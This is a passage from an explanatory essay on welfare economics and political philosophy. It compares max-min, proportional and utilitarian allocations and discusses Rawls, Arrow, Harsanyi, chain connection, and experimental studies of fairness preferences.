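| Group | Equality | Peak for the worst-off | Far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off | 20 | 40 | 220 |
| Middle | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| Worst-off | 20 | 22 | 17.5 |
| Total | 60 | 87 | 307.5 |

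Max-min fairness chooses the peak, where the total is 71.7% below its maximum, while proportional fairness chooses the far end, where the total is largest. Moving from the far end to the peak takes 50 units from the two better-off groups for each unit that the worst-off group gains. The conditions therefore do not keep the loss small or rule out extreme exchanges. Rawls needs the separate prediction that just institutions would not produce a diagram like this one.

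Arrow thought close-knitness, the idea that everyone's prospects rise together, looked plainly false. A government could cut welfare payments and the income tax on high earners, which would help the rich and hurt the poor. Arrow added that if all prospects did rise together, maximising the minimum would be the same in practice as maximising the total.

Shenoy and Martin reply that Arrow confused the two conditions. The tax cut is not a counterexample to chain connection, because the worst-off do not gain from it. They also point out that the two principles can recommend different policies even when chain connection holds, contrary to what Arrow, and Rawls in 1971, wrote. Rawls's revised edition claims only that the principles have "somewhat similar" consequences, and only where the advantages of the better-off help the worst-off.

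Income tax gives an idea of where that region might lie. According to Arrow, the economy becomes close-knit when taxes on the more able are so high that raising them further would bring in less money for the worst-off. In Stern's model, the max-min planner stops raising taxes at that point.

#### Which utility sets qualify

Shenoy and Martin also formally define chain connection. Under their definition, if the best-off and worst-off groups both do at least as well in one feasible outcome as in another, every group in between must too. The condition always holds with two groups, because there is no group in between.

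With three or more players, chain connection excludes most of the utility sets in the theory of the price of fairness. For example, when three players divide one unit of a resource, moving from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.52, 0.25, 0.23) helps the richest and the poorest at the expense of the middle player, which chain connection forbids.

Under this definition, if the best-off and worst-off both do at least as well in one Pareto-efficient outcome as in another, everyone does, so the two outcomes must be identical. Between different efficient outcomes, the worst-off can therefore gain only if the best-off lose, and the efficient outcomes form a single line. A society that can adjust only one thing, such as a tax rate, might have a utility set like this, but a planner who can divide a resource freely among three or more players does not.

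This condition also removes some of the cases that favour max-min fairness. In the earlier project with three players, max-min fairness had the larger total because enlarging the project helped the poorest and richest players and hurt the middle one. If three groups keep their order and the utility set is convex, chain connection rules out every such reversal. Moving from the proportional to the max-min outcome helps the worst-off group and hurts the best-off, so whether the middle group gains or loses, no group that gains started above one that loses. With four groups, a reversal is possible again, because one middle group can gain while the other loses.

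Close-knitness fails when one player has a resource that no one else can use, as in the first section's example with three players.

### Whether utilities can be added

Adding up people's utilities requires measuring them in the same unit, and Arrow explains why many economists doubt that a planner can do this. The evidence about a person's utility comes from that person's choices, and ordinary choices show only which option the person prefers, not by how much. Choices between gambles show more, but they still don't determine the unit for each person.

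The rules require different comparisons between people. To maximise the total, a planner must compare one person's gains with another's losses. Raw max-min fairness, as Arrow notes, only requires ranking people by how well off they are. Nash's solution requires no comparison between people, because rescaling one person's utility does not change it. Anyone who criticises Nash's solution for producing a smaller total is therefore relying on comparisons that the solution does not use.

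Measuring cost by the total also favours the utilitarian rule, because that rule maximises the total and no other rule can score higher. A different standard can reverse the result. The table shows how far each allocation in the running example falls short of the best possible score on each of three standards.

| Standard | Utilitarian | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
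| Total | 0 | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Lowest utility | 56.3% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Product of utilities | 25.0% | 0 | 2.0% |

Harsanyi defends comparing how well off different people are by pointing out that everyone makes such comparisons. We judge which friend would enjoy a present more, and officials judge which group would benefit most from help. To compare two people, Harsanyi says, I should imagine having each person's circumstances, tastes and history. If the same psychological laws govern everybody, there is a correct answer to how well off I would be in each case, even though we often get it wrong.

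A more practical reply is that life-years, minutes of delay and money can be added without knowing how much each person values them. A funder, for example, has good reason to ask how many life-years a transplant programme produces in total.

The planner can add up life-years, but maximising the total also requires the judgement that a year is worth the same whoever receives it. In Arrow's example about money, a person with haemophilia might have needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as secure from bleeding as other people, so an equal income would not have made that person as well off as others.

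This example is also a problem for Rawls. Adding health to the list of primary goods would require a way of weighing it against income, and Arrow thinks this is as hard in principle as comparing utilities. If Rawls could reduce everything to one primary good, a utilitarian could add up that good. The difference principle would still need less information, because it only has to identify who has least. Even Harsanyi accepts this as a practical advantage and recommends the principle as an approximation for studying income tax.

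### What people choose

Experiments can test what people prefer when they must weigh the total against the minimum. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, put groups behind an approximate veil of ignorance to see whether the members would agree unanimously on a principle, and whether they would choose to maximise the welfare of the worst-off. Most groups preferred to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income.

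Later experiments of this kind had 470 participants at two sites. The groups discussed the choice for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. When participants ranked four principles, only 11% put maximising the lowest income first. A guaranteed floor had an average rank of 1.6, where 1 is the best.

These results count against the prediction that people behind a veil would choose max-min fairness. They also count against Harsanyi's prediction, because people who wanted only the highest average would not add a floor. But they don't show whether people prefer proportional or max-min fairness, since that depends on the height of the floor. In the running example, a floor of 0.4 gives utilities of (0.8, 0.4) and loses 4% of the total. A floor of 1/2 gives the proportionally fair allocation, and a floor of 4/7 gives the max-min one.

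Rawls's difference principle is also hard to defend against mixed views that protect basic liberties and guarantee everyone an adequate minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* reports that Rawls later accepted that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the principle over these views, because they don't expose anyone to the intolerable outcomes that would justify such a cautious rule.

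A laboratory session has much lower stakes than Rawls's original position, where the choice settles a person's prospects for life and those of their descendants. People may be more willing to gamble with an afternoon's pay. *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, 2003) reports that judgements about fair distribution combine several principles and vary predictably with other factors, so the preference for a floor may not carry over to other settings.

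In an online survey in early 2012, Joe-Wong and colleagues asked people to judge allocations between others. They received 143 responses, of which 110 were complete. Each of the six questions described a data centre with two clients and asked participants to rank, from best to worst, five ways to divide the resources.

The participants formed two groups of about equal size (52 people each on the first question), one putting more weight on efficiency and the other on equality. Both groups disliked leaving a client with nothing. On the second question, the option that gave one client no jobs came last, even though another option completed fewer jobs in total.

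Joe-Wong and colleagues present the survey as a demonstration of a method. The participants were mainly staff and students in electrical engineering and computer science at two American universities. Joe-Wong and colleagues also looked for fairness formulas that could explain each person's rankings. No single setting fitted everyone, and the best ones fitted only 50% of the first group and 60% of the second.

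At least one of the questions could not have distinguished a preference for proportional fairness from a preference for efficiency alone. In the second question, each job for client A needs 1 processor and 4 terabytes of storage, each job for client B needs 3 processors and 1 terabyte, and the centre has 108 processors and 180 terabytes. Max-min fairness gives each client 27 jobs, or 54 in total. The largest possible total is about 62, with 39 jobs for A and 23 for B, and this allocation is also proportionally fair.
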